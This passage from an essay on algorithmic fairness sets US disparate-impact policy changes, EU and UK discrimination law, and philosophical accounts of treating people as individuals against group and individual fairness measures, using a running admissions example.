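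The effect is greatest where disparate impact existed only in agency rules. Title VI contains no disparate-impact provision, and the Justice Department deleted the doctrine from its own Title VI regulations in December 2025. The law firm Ogletree lists similar steps by the departments of Transportation, Agriculture, Labor and the Interior. The federal consumer finance regulator has removed disparate impact from its rule on credit discrimination, although Black and colleagues point out that courts have consistently read the underlying statute to include it. Black and colleagues also found that lenders tested their models mainly because of routine inspections by regulators. A change of policy may therefore matter more in lending than in employment, where the EEOC mostly waits for workers to complain.

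In June 2026 the Justice Department announced the Office of Legal Counsel's conclusion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. Several changes followed within weeks:

- On 30 June the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that this does not overturn the Supreme Court decisions that permit some such plans.
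- On 21 July it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports on race and sex that larger employers have filed since 1966, as Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years*, reported. The EEOC's chair argued that the reports encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Former Democratic commissioners replied that the agency needs them to find patterns of discrimination.
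- On 31 July a rule took effect that removed the Uniform Guidelines from the regulations on federal hiring. The law firm NT Lakis expects little practical effect on private employers.

The EEOC has also voted to withdraw its guidance on arrest and conviction records, a common source of disparate-impact claims.

The EEOC is also moving to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, and the four-fifths rule with them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the federal regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the change would not bind the other agencies that use the Guidelines. Yet the government had just renewed the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers'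 association.

Private workers can still sue, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that employers will still face liability after the Guidelines are gone. Statistics also remain useful as evidence of intentional discrimination, which the EEOC now prioritizes. An employer that stops calculating selection rates may therefore not learn of a problem until a plaintiff's expert finds it.

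The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on Title VII is official policy within the executive branch but does not bind judges, so the larger question is whether courts will accept its reading. The opinion treats disparate impact purely as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent, in Scalia's phrase, and relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read a similar requirement into voting-rights law. Former leaders of the federal equal-employment agencies have replied, in a statement summarised by the law firm Husch Blackwell, that the opinion relies on a concurrence no other justice joined and ignores how the *Ricci* majority reconciled disparate-treatment and disparate-impact claims.

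The opinion is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the case that started the doctrine. The opinion would presume that aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are job-related, and would let an employer defend a practice as merely rational or helpful. Duke Power would probably have won under this new standard, since it used both and a vice-president testified that the company expected them to improve the overall quality of its workforce.

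## European and British law: direct and indirect discrimination

American courts derived disparate impact from a statute that at first did not mention it, and they still disagree about how it fits with disparate treatment. European and British legislation defines both rules, as indirect and direct discrimination, and Britain's highest court has explained the purpose of each. These definitions and explanations make it easier to check whether anti-discrimination belongs with group measures, where Binns's table puts it.

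### Four directives and one Act

An EU directive requires member states to write at least its minimum standard into national law. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) describes four such directives on discrimination, which apply to private companies as well as public bodies.

| Directive | Characteristics | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Racial Equality (2000) | Race, ethnic origin | Work, welfare, education, goods and services |
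| Employment (2000) | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Work |
| Gender Access (2004) | Sex | Goods and services, except media content, advertising and education |
| Gender Equality (2006) | Sex | Work and social security |

A gap in lending between religious groups, however large, falls outside all four directives unless it is also a gap between ethnic groups. Many member states go further in their own law. The United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 uses the same definitions across all the areas it covers. It derives largely from EU law and stayed in force after the country left the EU in 2020.

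### Direct discrimination and the comparator

Under the directives, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than someone else in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. The other person, called the comparator, may be hypothetical. Section 23 of the Equality Act requires that there be "no material difference" between the two people's circumstances. If a university rejects an applicant from group A who scored 1500, but would have admitted the same applicant had they belonged to group B, it has discriminated directly. Good intentions are not a defence, and the usefulness of the policy usually isn't either. The exceptions are narrow, such as a genuine occupational requirement, although British law also allows employers to justify direct discrimination by age.

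This is a like-cases test, which *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, traces to Aristotle. But it covers far fewer cases than the Lipschitz condition. An admissions officer who accepts one applicant from B with 1500 and rejects another on a whim violates the Lipschitz condition under the raw metric, but has not discriminated directly, because the whim had nothing to do with a protected characteristic.

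The comparator test also has the weakness that Westen found in the maxim, since someone must first decide which situations are comparable. Wachter and colleagues mention decisions in which courts would not compare "workers" with "employees", partly because workers have less education on average. If a group has less education because of past discrimination, a court that reasons this way will never examine the disadvantage. Machine learning adds to the difficulty. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a model's whole purpose is often to find relevant differences between people, so its owner can nearly always name one.

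### Essop and the unexplained gap

Section 19 of the Equality Act defines indirect discrimination by four conditions:

1. An organisation applies a rule to people with and without a protected characteristic.
2. The rule puts people who share the characteristic at a particular disadvantage.
3. It puts the claimant at that disadvantage.
4. The organisation cannot show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

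The UK Supreme Court's *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017) concerned 49 civil servants who had failed a general skills test required for promotion. Consultants had found that the pass rate of ethnic-minority candidates was 40.3% of the white rate, and the pass rate of candidates aged 35 or older was 37.4% of the rate for younger ones. Each gap had a 0.1% probability of arising by chance, and nobody could explain why the gaps existed.

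The Home Office argued that the claimants had to prove why their group did worse and that each of them had failed for that reason. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lady Hale wrote that no version of the definition of indirect discrimination since the 1970s had expressly required an explanation. Women have lower chess grades than men on average, and there is no agreed reason why, but an employer that required a high chess grade would still put women at a disadvantage. The reason also does not have to be unlawful or within the employer's control. It may be genetic, like height, or social, like the expectation that women will look after children.

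In Binns's account, a university must decide whether a gap comes from personal choices or unjust structures before it can select a fairness measure. A claimant under British law does not have to explain the gap. Applicants from group A need only point out that the 1500 cutoff admits 10% of them and 50% of group B. The cause can still matter later, because an employer may show that a particular claimant failed because they arrived late or did not prepare. In that case, the rule did not disadvantage the claimant, even though it disadvantaged the group. This defence resembles the luck egalitarian's distinction between choice and circumstance, but it concerns one person's conduct rather than a group's average conduct.

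Lady Hale also explained the purpose of each prohibition. The ban on direct discrimination "aims to achieve equality of treatment". The ban on indirect discrimination assumes equal treatment and aims at "a level playing field", where people do not face requirements that many in their group cannot meet and that nobody can justify. This only superficially supports the usual pairing of direct discrimination with individual measures and indirect discrimination with group ones, because the third condition in section 19 means that nobody can win damages for a selection rate alone. A claimant must also have personally suffered the disadvantage, much as the four employees in *Connecticut v. Teal* had.

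### Justifying a rule

Unequal results are lawful if the organisation can justify the rule that produces them, as with fitness standards for firefighters. Lady Hale saw "no shame" in having to do so. The rule must serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary to achieve it. According to guidance from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, which Wachter and colleagues quote in their paper on bias preservation, this is a balancing exercise that includes asking whether the aim outweighs the discriminatory effect and whether an alternative could achieve the aim "without too much difficulty".

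That is more demanding than the American Office of Legal Counsel's view that an alternative must work just as well. In the admissions example, the lottery that satisfies the Lipschitz condition under the raw metric would give group A about eight more places than the 1500 cutoff, but would produce about six fewer graduates. A British university might have to explain why it prefers the extra graduates. A tribunal would probably accept its explanation, since the lottery also turns away strong applicants by chance, but the point is arguable. The university could not use separate cutoffs to reach the alternative 30–30 split, because they would be direct discrimination.

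### How large a gap, and between whom

European law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Wachter and colleagues (2020) collected the phrases that the Court of Justice of the European Union has used instead, such as "considerably more women than men" and "a far greater number". The Court has found a sufficient disadvantage where women made up 80% or 87% of the people affected. An Advocate General, who advises the Court's judges, thought 60% would probably be too low.

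These percentages describe the people whom a rule harms, and they can mislead when a group is small. Let r be group A's share of the rejected applicants and a its share of the admitted ones. Wachter and colleagues distinguish two tests that judges have used, usually without naming them:

- **Demographic disparity:** r > a. Its absence is statistical parity.
- **Negative dominance:** r > 50% > a.

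With the 1500 cutoff, group A makes up 64% of the rejected (90 of 140) and 17% of the admitted (10 of 60), so both tests show a disadvantage. If group A had only ten members and one were admitted, the selection rates would still be 10% and 50%, but A would make up only 15% of the rejected (9 of 59), and negative dominance would no longer show a disadvantage. The same problem arises for Sikh men under a ban on beards in Britain. Roughly 37% of British men have facial hair and fewer than 1% are Sikh, so even if the ban excludes every Sikh man, Sikhs are only about 2% of those it excludes.

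Wachter and colleagues are right to reject the negative dominance test. It did little harm in the early sex discrimination cases, because women are about half the population, but it reduces protection for ethnic minorities because they are minorities. An employer could even defend a rule that harms women by dividing them into smaller ethnic groups, none of which makes up a majority of the people harmed.

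*Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. The Court of Justice recommended comparing the proportions of men who could and could not satisfy the rule with the same proportions for women. In this case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women qualified, a difference that did not seem to the Court large enough to indicate indirect discrimination. But 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men did not qualify, so women were 38% more likely to lack protection.

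### Conditional demographic disparity

A raw comparison of selection rates may reflect a factor that the decision-maker is entitled to consider. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend conditional demographic disparity, which Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders had proposed earlier. Someone chooses a legitimate factor R, such as the grade average, and compares r and a only among people with the same value of R. There is a disparity against the protected group if

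r_R > a_R.

Its absence means that people with the same value of R have the same selection rate in both groups:

P(admitted | A, R) = P(admitted | B, R).

In the published data on graduate admissions to six Berkeley departments, for example, women were 46% of rejected applicants but only 32% of admitted ones, which is a demographic disparity. When the shares are calculated within each department and then averaged, weighted by number of applicants, women were 40% of those rejected and 42% of those admitted, which slightly reverses the disparity.

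In the admissions example, everyone with 1500 or more gets in and no one below 1500 does, so A and B have identical selection rates within each score band. (The rates are all 100% or 0%, which leaves either r or a undefined in each band, so here one has to compare selection rates.) But this result depends on how wide the bands are. If the university puts 1450 and 1500 in one band, the selection rate in that band is 33% for A and 50% for B.

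The factor held constant matters more than anything else in the calculation, as a comparison of the 1500 cutoff with the 30–30 split shows.

| Factor held constant | 1500 cutoff | 30–30 split | Equivalent measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A has the lower selection rate | No gap | Statistical parity |
| Test score | No gap | B has the lower rate at 1450 and 1500 | Equal treatment of equal raw scores |
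| Test score, with 100 points added in A | A has the lower rate at an adjusted 1550 | No gap | Equal treatment of equal adjusted scores |
| Actual graduation | A has much lower rates | A has slightly higher rates | Equalised odds |

All four rows are group measures, because they compare selection rates. But the second is close to what the raw metric requires, since it treats applicants with the same score alike, and the third is close to what the group-adjusted metric requires. This supports Binns's claim that either family of measures can express either assumption about the gap. A university can also make a disparity disappear by choosing what to hold constant, so the key question is whether holding the test score constant is legitimate.

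Wachter and colleagues leave that choice to judges and regulators because they think developers lack the democratic legitimacy to decide which factors count or how much disparity is too much. They offer the measure only as a standard summary of the evidence. They also warn against searching through every possible factor, since some will show a gap by chance.

### When the condition is what the claimant disputes

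The UK Supreme Court faced this problem in a case it decided together with *Essop*. Mr Naeem, an imam, worked as a prison chaplain on a pay scale that rose with length of service. Until 2002, the Prison Service had not given Muslim chaplains salaried jobs because it thought there were too few Muslim prisoners to justify them. In April 2011, Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 on average and Christian chaplains £33,811. A Muslim and a Christian chaplain who had started on the same day and had the same appraisals earned the same.

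Holding the starting date constant therefore removes the gap. The Employment Appeal Tribunal did something very similar by leaving chaplains hired before 2002 out of the comparison, and it found no indirect discrimination. The Supreme Court rejected that approach, holding that the comparison must include everyone affected by the pay scale and must not "incorporate the disputed condition".

The same reasoning applies to the 1500 cutoff. If an applicant from A challenges the university's reliance on test scores, the university can't reply that people with the same score got the same decision. The rates of 10% and 50% establish the disadvantage, and the score becomes relevant only when the university tries to justify using it. In the example, the university has good evidence for that justification because the score predicts graduation equally well in both groups. Similarly, Wachter and colleagues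 argue in their paper on bias preservation that a system should satisfy the conditional measure once a court has accepted the justification. Before then, a low conditional disparity may show only that decisions follow the score, which is the practice being challenged.

Mr Naeem lost in the end because the tribunal that heard the evidence had found the pay scale a proportionate way of moving to a shorter scale. The Supreme Court could overturn that finding only if the tribunal had made an error of law.

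### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming measures

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter and colleagues relate fairness measures to the distinction between formal and substantive equality. Formal equality means treating like cases alike, while substantive equality means recognising that groups start from different positions and trying to reduce the differences. They argue that EU law ultimately aims at substantive equality, but acknowledge that the duties this creates for companies are unsettled.

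They then sort the measures by whether a classifier that predicts its target perfectly would always satisfy them. A measure is bias-preserving if it would, and bias-transforming otherwise. As Hardt and colleagues noted, even a perfect predictor of graduation fails statistical parity when base rates differ. But it satisfies equalised odds, equal opportunity, predictive parity and equal calibration, because it makes no errors in either group. Of the five group measures defined for the admissions example, these four are therefore bias-preserving and statistical parity is bias-transforming.

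The division depends on what caused the disparity in the target itself. If racism on campus keeps members of group A from graduating, using a measure that a perfect predictor satisfies will pass the effects of that racism on to future applicants. This fits Binns's pairing of equal calibration with the assumption that gaps are benign. It is also a further reason to doubt his suggestion that equal error rates could reflect an assumption that structures are unjust.

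The terms "bias-preserving" and "bias-transforming" can mislead. Wachter and colleagues accept that preserving a difference is right when the target is beyond dispute, as with a biopsy result. A bias-transforming measure, in turn, can leave differences unchanged. Conditional parity belongs in that class, but if the condition is the test score, the 1500 cutoff satisfies it and group A still gets only ten places. The Lipschitz condition with the raw metric would also count as bias-transforming, because a perfect predictor would violate it by admitting nine of the ten applicants from B with 1600 and rejecting the tenth, although they are at distance zero. Yet the raw metric uses the scores exactly as they are. Wachter and colleagues value bias-transforming measures because somebody has to choose openly which differences to accept, whereas under equalised odds the choice is made by default.

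They recommend these measures for decisions about people wherever significant disparities are already known. They add that using a bias-preserving measure in such a setting is legal, but can create a presumption of discrimination that the user must rebut. This seems too strong, at least for Britain, because a claimant under section 19 challenges a rule and its effects, not the statistic used to audit it. A company that checked its model only for equalised odds would have nothing to justify if its selection rates happened to be equal.

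In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law: Or Why the Law is not a Decision Tree* (2023), Hilde Weerts, Raphaële Xenidis and colleagues object more generally to matching fairness measures with legal rules. Courts assess disadvantage and proportionality in context, so satisfying a measure cannot guarantee that a system is lawful. Wachter and colleagues largely agree. In their 2020 paper, they call the European approach "contextual equality" and doubt that anyone could or should automate it. But in their later paper they also offer developers a checklist for choosing a measure, and Weerts and colleagues' objection applies to tools of that kind. A checklist can still help a developer who has to choose a measure before any court is involved, as long as nobody treats completing it as a legal defence.

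### When a proxy amounts to direct discrimination

Wachter and colleagues expect direct discrimination by algorithms to be rare, and most legal writing focuses on indirect discrimination. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth dispute this emphasis in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023). They argue that some models discriminate directly even without a protected characteristic as an input. The distinction matters because a company can justify indirect discrimination but usually not direct discrimination.

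In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council based a benefit on the state retirement age, which was then different for men and women. Because that criterion corresponded exactly with sex, the House of Lords treated it as direct discrimination. Training a model on past hiring decisions may produce similar criteria. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

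Few proxies are exact, which complicates the argument. Most women's CVs don't mention a women's club, so the tool would have harmed only some women. The argument may still hold, because European courts treat refusing to hire someone because she is pregnant as direct sex discrimination. Their reason is that only women can suffer this disadvantage, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time. A score built from hundreds of weak signals is much harder to classify, because some men will share any combination of them.

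Lady Hale commented in *Essop* that if every ethnic-minority or older candidate had failed the test, the case would have been closer to direct discrimination. In the admissions example, raising the single cutoff from 1500 to 1550 would reduce group A's places from ten to none. But 70 applicants from B would also fail, so a low score would still not be an exact proxy for belonging to A. On the ordinary view, the cutoff would still be a matter of indirect discrimination, unless the university had raised it to keep A out.

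Adams-Prassl and colleagues also draw on cases about unconscious bias. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), the House of Lords held that a decision-maker can discriminate directly without realising it. If a biased manager's decisions are direct discrimination, it would be odd to treat the same pattern as indirect discrimination once a model has learned it from the manager's records. This argument is persuasive where the training data consist of such decisions, but less so for a model that predicts graduation or repayment, where an earlier decision-maker's prejudice may not have been involved.

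### Positive action

If adding points because of a person's group is direct discrimination, a group-adjusted metric is lawful only where the law permits positive action, which means favouring a disadvantaged group to offset its disadvantage. Three Court of Justice decisions on jobs for women set the limits of positive action.

- ***Kalanke* (1995):** The city-state of Bremen automatically preferred women to equally qualified men in grades where women were under-represented. The Court ruled that such "absolute and unconditional priority" went too far.
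- ***Marschall* (1997):** North Rhine-Westphalia had a similar rule, but let reasons specific to a male candidate tip the balance in his favour. The Court accepted it, noting that employers' stereotypes can put women at a disadvantage even against men with equal qualifications.
- ***Abrahamsson* (2000):** A Swedish rule required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better-qualified rival, unless the difference in merit was too great. The Court rejected it.

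Suppose an employer uses the test scores to fill jobs, and group A consists of women and group B of men. With 60 jobs, a cutoff of 1500 leaves no ties to break, so the rule in *Marschall* changes nothing. With 50 jobs, the 30 men who scored 1550 or more are hired, and 30 people tie at 1500 for the other 20 jobs. A lottery would give about seven of these jobs to women. A preference for women could give them ten, unless something about an individual man outweighed it. Either way, women get far fewer than half of the 50 jobs.

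*Abrahamsson* leaves slightly more room than this, because the Court said that an employer may prefer a candidate whose merits are "equivalent or substantially equivalent". If a 50-point difference counts as substantially equivalent, the employer with 60 jobs could prefer the twenty women with 1450 to the twenty men with 1500, and would arrive at the 30–30 split. These women have a 60% chance of success and the men 70%. Deciding whether that is close enough requires a similarity metric, and the Court gave no numerical threshold. Even then, the employer would have to assess each candidate individually, so it could not add 100 points to every woman's score and leave the selection to a model.

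Similarly, section 159 of Britain's Equality Act lets an employer prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group who is "as qualified as" another candidate, but not as a standing policy. European and British employers can therefore use group membership to choose between nearly equal candidates, but generally not to correct the scores that rank them. On this point, European and British law is closer to the American ban on adjusting test scores than the European commitment to substantive equality might suggest.

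### Sensitive data and the AI Act

An organisation can calculate these group measures only if it knows, or can infer, who belongs to which group. Wachter and colleagues admit that their recommendation of conditional demographic disparity implicitly calls for collecting more of this data. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not restricted in this way, so disparities between those groups are easier to check. Claimants also have difficulty getting the data they need, because the Court of Justice has held that employers need not hand over other applicants' personal data. However, an employer's refusal to disclose anything can help to shift the burden of proof.

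The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, created an exception for finding and correcting bias. Article 10(5), as adopted, lets providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, university admissions and credit scoring, process these special categories of data where strictly necessary. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must also restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

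As adopted, the exception covers the provider that develops a system but not a university or employer that only uses one. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it with Article 4a, which would extend to organisations that use AI systems and, under certain conditions, to systems that are not high-risk. A university that buys its model from a supplier would benefit most from this change, and should check which text is in force before collecting any data.

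Permission to process the data does not change the rules on discrimination. A provider may use applicants' ethnicity to find a gap in selection rates, but it still needs a justification under the rules on positive action if it closes the gap by giving the groups different cutoffs.

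## Individual justice: being judged on one's own case

Under EU law, an employer may prefer a woman to a man of nearly equal merit only if it assesses each candidate individually. The last entry in Binns's table draws on a similar idea, pairing individual measures with individual justice, the demand to judge each case on its own facts without generalising from others. Binns thinks this pairing is a mistake. If he is right, supporters of individual measures lose what may be their most appealing argument, that their measures, unlike group measures, do not treat people as members of groups.

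### Aristotle, Schauer and *Rice v. Cayetano*

Binns starts from Aristotle's remark that there are things "about which it is not possible to pronounce rightly in general terms", including human behaviour. The remark comes from a discussion of equity in Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle says that laws have to be general and so sometimes go wrong in a case the lawmaker did not foresee. A judge should then decide as the lawmaker would have done, while the general law stays in force for all other cases.

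Modern versions of the idea are broader. Frederick Schauer calls it "particularised" justice. German lawyers speak of *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, "justice in the particular case". The title of Gabriele Britz's 2008 book on statistical discrimination contrasts this with generalisation. Binns's definition is the strictest because it requires the decision-maker to disregard anything learned from similar earlier cases, which is much more than Aristotle asked for.

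Binns also says that American "jurors" (he presumably meant "jurists") have objected to judging one person by a generalisation about similar people. The words he quotes come from Justice Kennedy's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000). Hawaii let only descendants of people who lived on the islands in 1778 vote for the trustees of a state agency. The Court held that Hawaii was using ancestry as a proxy for race, and that the rule violated the Fifteenth Amendment's ban on racial discrimination in voting.

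Kennedy was objecting to "an inquiry into ancestral lines", not to generalisation as such, when he wrote of "respect based on the unique personality each of us possesses". He contrasted ancestry with a person's "own merit and essential qualities", and a university that ranks applicants by test score would say it is judging those. In *Manhart*, the Court similarly stopped a pension fund from generalising about women but not about people of a certain age. American law therefore forbids some generalisations but gives little support to a principle against all of them.

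### Two applicants with the same file

Binns argues against pairing individual fairness measures with individual justice. A trained model gives everyone with the same features the same result, based on how earlier people with those features fared, so each point in the metric's space is in effect a group. These groups are smaller than "women" or "group A", but the model still generalises about their members. Supporters of individual measures therefore can't use individual justice as an argument against group measures.

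In the admissions example, the raw metric sorts the 200 applicants into seven groups of 10 to 50 people. Forty applicants scored 1450, and the 1500 cutoff rejects all of them, although 24 would graduate.

Suppose that two of the 40, Ruth and Dana, are both from group B and have identical files. Ruth spent her last year at school nursing her father, who has since recovered, while Dana had an ordinary year. The application form doesn't ask about this. Suppose also that the 60% chance of graduating at this score is really an average. Four of the 40 have a reason like Ruth's and an 80% chance, which leaves the other 36 with about 58%:

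(4 × 0.80 + 36 × 0.58) / 40 ≈ 0.60.

On the full facts, Ruth has a better chance than anyone who scored 1500. The model cannot distinguish her from Dana.

The Lipschitz condition makes this worse. If the metric uses only what is in the files, then d(Ruth, Dana) = 0, and the two must have the same chance of a place. An admissions officer who learns about Ruth's father and admits her but not Dana violates the condition by the largest possible margin. Statistical parity allows the officer to do this, because it restricts only the total for each group. A university could read every application in full, choose the 30 most deserving people from each group, and satisfy parity. So the family of measures that supposedly expresses individual justice can forbid judging applicants on their own cases, even where group measures allow it.

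Dwork and colleagues have a partial answer, since they define the metric over people, not files. In principle, a metric could place Ruth far from Dana, and the officer could then treat them differently. But nobody can calculate a distance from unrecorded facts, and a model that uses only the files would still give both the same result.

Binns's argument also needs a qualification, because the predictive model, not the Lipschitz condition, generalises from past cases. A committee could satisfy the condition with a points scheme written by hand, without any data on earlier applicants. The scheme would still treat Ruth and Dana alike, but only because it is a general rule. The argument applies more directly to the merit version of individual fairness, which ranks people by expected payoff, an average over everyone with the same features.

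### Can anyone judge without generalising?

Schauer responds to the demand for individual justice by arguing that all judgement relies on generalisation. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, quotes his doubt that it is plausible to object to every sound generalisation that has exceptions. Liu and Liang (2020) draw on Schauer to show that evidence about a particular person is also statistical. If someone calls another person "sweetie", we infer that they are a couple only because people who talk this way usually are.

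Ruth's explanation also relies on generalisations about other people. It counts in her favour because caring for a sick parent usually takes time away from studying, and because students who get that time back usually do better. An officer who disregarded everything she knew about other people would have no reason to think her explanation improved Ruth's prospects.

*Differences That Make a Difference* calls profiling "a universal feature of human cognition and practice". In its example, an employer expects an ambitious young woman to leave and raise children, and she asks not to be judged by her group. The employer could ask about her plans instead, but it would then be relying on the generalisation that people who say they plan to stay usually do.

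If Schauer is right, every decision anyone makes violates the strict principle, so the principle gives us no reason to prefer one family of measures to the other, or a human decision-maker to a model. This supports Binns's claim that individual measures cannot be defended by appeal to individual justice, but it weakens his further suggestion that people who care about the principle should perhaps not use machine learning at all.

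A more modest principle survives, and it is closer to Aristotle's. A decision-maker should be willing to consider any relevant fact about a person, including facts that no rule or form anticipated. A human reader can do this, whereas a model with a fixed list of inputs cannot, whichever fairness measure it satisfies. (A language model that reads personal statements is less limited, though it still sees only what the university lets applicants send.)

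### Respect, information and control

Several philosophers have explained treating someone as an individual in ways that allow generalisation. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), Eidelson distinguishes a thin sense of the phrase from one that involves respect. In the thin sense, it means deciding case by case, using narrower groups instead of wider ones. The footballer David James meant this when he praised the manager Harry Redknapp for adjusting training to each player. A town also treats dogs as individuals in this sense if it tests each one for safety instead of banning certain breeds. Whether the tests are worthwhile depends on what they cost and how many mistakes they prevent.

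Eidelson argues that people are owed more than dogs are because they are autonomous and partly make themselves who they are through their choices. Anyone who judges them must therefore give reasonable weight to evidence of those choices, if it is relevant and reasonably available. In his example, an employer rejects a job applicant for his criminal record despite obvious evidence that he has reformed. The employer may consult statistics on reoffending but may not ignore what the applicant has done since. In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) had already denied that the requirement means avoiding "inductive generalization".

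Ruth has a good complaint on this account, since she chose to nurse her father and that choice reveals a lot about her. A fever on the day of the test would not be a choice, but it would matter indirectly by making her score poorer evidence of how she had used her time. Eidelson argues similarly that if racial bias distorts the evidence in university applications, treating people as individuals is a reason to take race into account to correct the distortion. On his view, respect for individuals can therefore support a group-adjusted metric, provided that the university also considers what each applicant has done. The Supreme Court took a very different view of respect for individuals three years later, in the *Harvard* case.

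Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen gives choices no special status. He says, in a definition Beeghly quotes, that we treat someone as an individual if our treatment of them reflects all the relevant information reasonably available to us, statistical or not, so the fever and the father matter in the same way.

Beeghly argues that Eidelson's and Lippert-Rasmussen's accounts are both too lenient when information is hard to get. She imagines a man on a bus who passes a gay-rights protest and silently thinks of the protesters as degenerates. He grew up in a sect that kept other views from him, and he can't get off the bus to learn more. He ignores no information that is reasonably available to him, so on both accounts he may count as treating the protesters as individuals. Neither Eidelson nor Lippert-Rasmussen claims to explain everything that is wrong with such a man, so the case shows a limit of their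 accounts but doesn't refute them.

However, it exposes a loophole for universities, because they write their own application forms. If the form has no space for family circumstances, the university can say it had no information about Ruth's father. The obvious fix is to count information as available if the university could get it with reasonable effort. Adding a text box takes almost no effort, but reading what 200 applicants write in it might take a few days, and checking whether it is true would take longer.

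Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, takes a different approach. A risk score is based on how often people with similar records were later arrested. An early version, developed for parole decisions in Chicago in 1933, sorted prisoners into nine groups by features such as marital status and work history, and gave the parole board each group's rearrest rate. Modern tools can use far more features, but Jorgensen says that "personalization is not the point", because a score still depends on what other people did, however detailed it is.

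In her view, the right to be treated as an individual is a claim to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. Wrongdoing by some people does not justify imposing extra burdens on others who resemble them. Authorities may use predictions, but only if people can know which features count and can deliberately avoid having them. Any burdens that people cannot avoid must be fairly shared or outweighed by benefits to the same people. She concludes that these conditions exclude the most common uses of algorithms in bail decisions and in policing street crime, though they might allow some uses against white-collar crime.

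Jorgensen adds that before we harm someone based on a prediction, we need to be confident that a little more information would not easily overturn it. Ruth's forecast fails this test, because a single fact raises it from 60% to 80%.

Her account only partly applies to university admissions. A citizen is entitled to a presumption of being law-abiding, but no applicant is entitled to a presumption of admission, and this university has to reject 140 people. The conditions about knowledge and control still make sense there. Applicants know about the test and can prepare for it, but they had no control over their childhood postcode.

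Other writers on criminal justice object more strongly to prediction. Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, builds on Jorgensen's work to argue that a fairer or more accurate COMPAS would still infringe the right to be treated as an individual. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, contrasts the law's careful evaluation of a person with algorithms that rely on patterns in a population. Ravid (2026), in *(Re)Individualizing Criminal Law*, fears that risk tools turn an autonomous individual into "merely a predicted object". These objections apply equally to both families of fairness measure, because satisfying a measure does not change the kind of evidence a prediction uses.

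### Would more features help?

Individual fairness measures restrict how a system uses the information it has. Most accounts of treating people as individuals concern which information the system should have, so a system that satisfies these measures may still fail to treat people as individuals by those standards.

| What treating someone as an individual requires | Does the Lipschitz condition guarantee it? |
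|---|---|
| Disregarding all other cases | No, and no human judge could do it either |
| Using narrow groups instead of wide ones | No, this depends on how many features the system uses |
| Using all relevant information reasonably available | No, a metric based on a single test score is enough |
| Giving weight to the person's own choices | Only if the metric includes them |
| Using known features that people can control, and sharing burdens fairly | The metric can leave out other features, but says nothing about how burdens are shared |

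A developer might respond by adding features, such as a question about family care. That question would separate Ruth from Dana, raising Ruth's forecast to 80% and lowering Dana's to 58%. It would also create a new group of four people whom the model treats alike, even though one may have nursed a parent for a year and another may have driven a grandmother to appointments.

More questions would divide people further, but only until each person had a unique file. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow 2²⁰ different files, about a million, and 33 allow 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive. Long before the 33rd question, most applicants would have a file unlike any earlier one. The model could then make a prediction only by treating some earlier applicants as similar enough. With a unique file, Ruth would still be judged by generalising from other people, and her result would depend more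 heavily on what the model counts as similar.

Extra features can also be irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical bank whose data happen to include several borrowers called Jamila who defaulted. A model trained on these data might reject the next Jamila because of her name, a very specific fact about her that has no bearing on whether she will repay. The encyclopedia also describes what the philosopher Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness". People in poor neighbourhoods who would repay a loan often find it hard to show that they differ from their neighbours. Finer features do little to help them unless those features record something that sets them apart.

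Lippert-Rasmussen's definition supports adding any relevant feature, whereas Jorgensen's conditions support a short list that people know about in advance. As Jorgensen notes, Lippert-Rasmussen himself warns that personalised treatment can leave people worse off and is in tension with applying the law equally to everyone. The university could sensibly compromise by publishing a few criteria and inviting applicants to explain anything the criteria miss.

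### Losing a place for the sake of a group

The man who lost an interview in Binns's opening example may object that the employer turned him away to improve the balance between men and women, whether or not it also generalised about him. His complaint fits what the legal scholar Patrick Shin calls the "Principle of Individual Priority", which Eidelson discusses. Under this principle, we may not justify treating a person worse by the expected benefit to a group, or by greater equality between groups.

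Binns's argument does not answer this complaint, because a model can generalise about everyone without rejecting anybody to balance the totals. Statistical parity does sometimes require such rejections, which gives supporters of individual measures a better argument than the one from individual justice.

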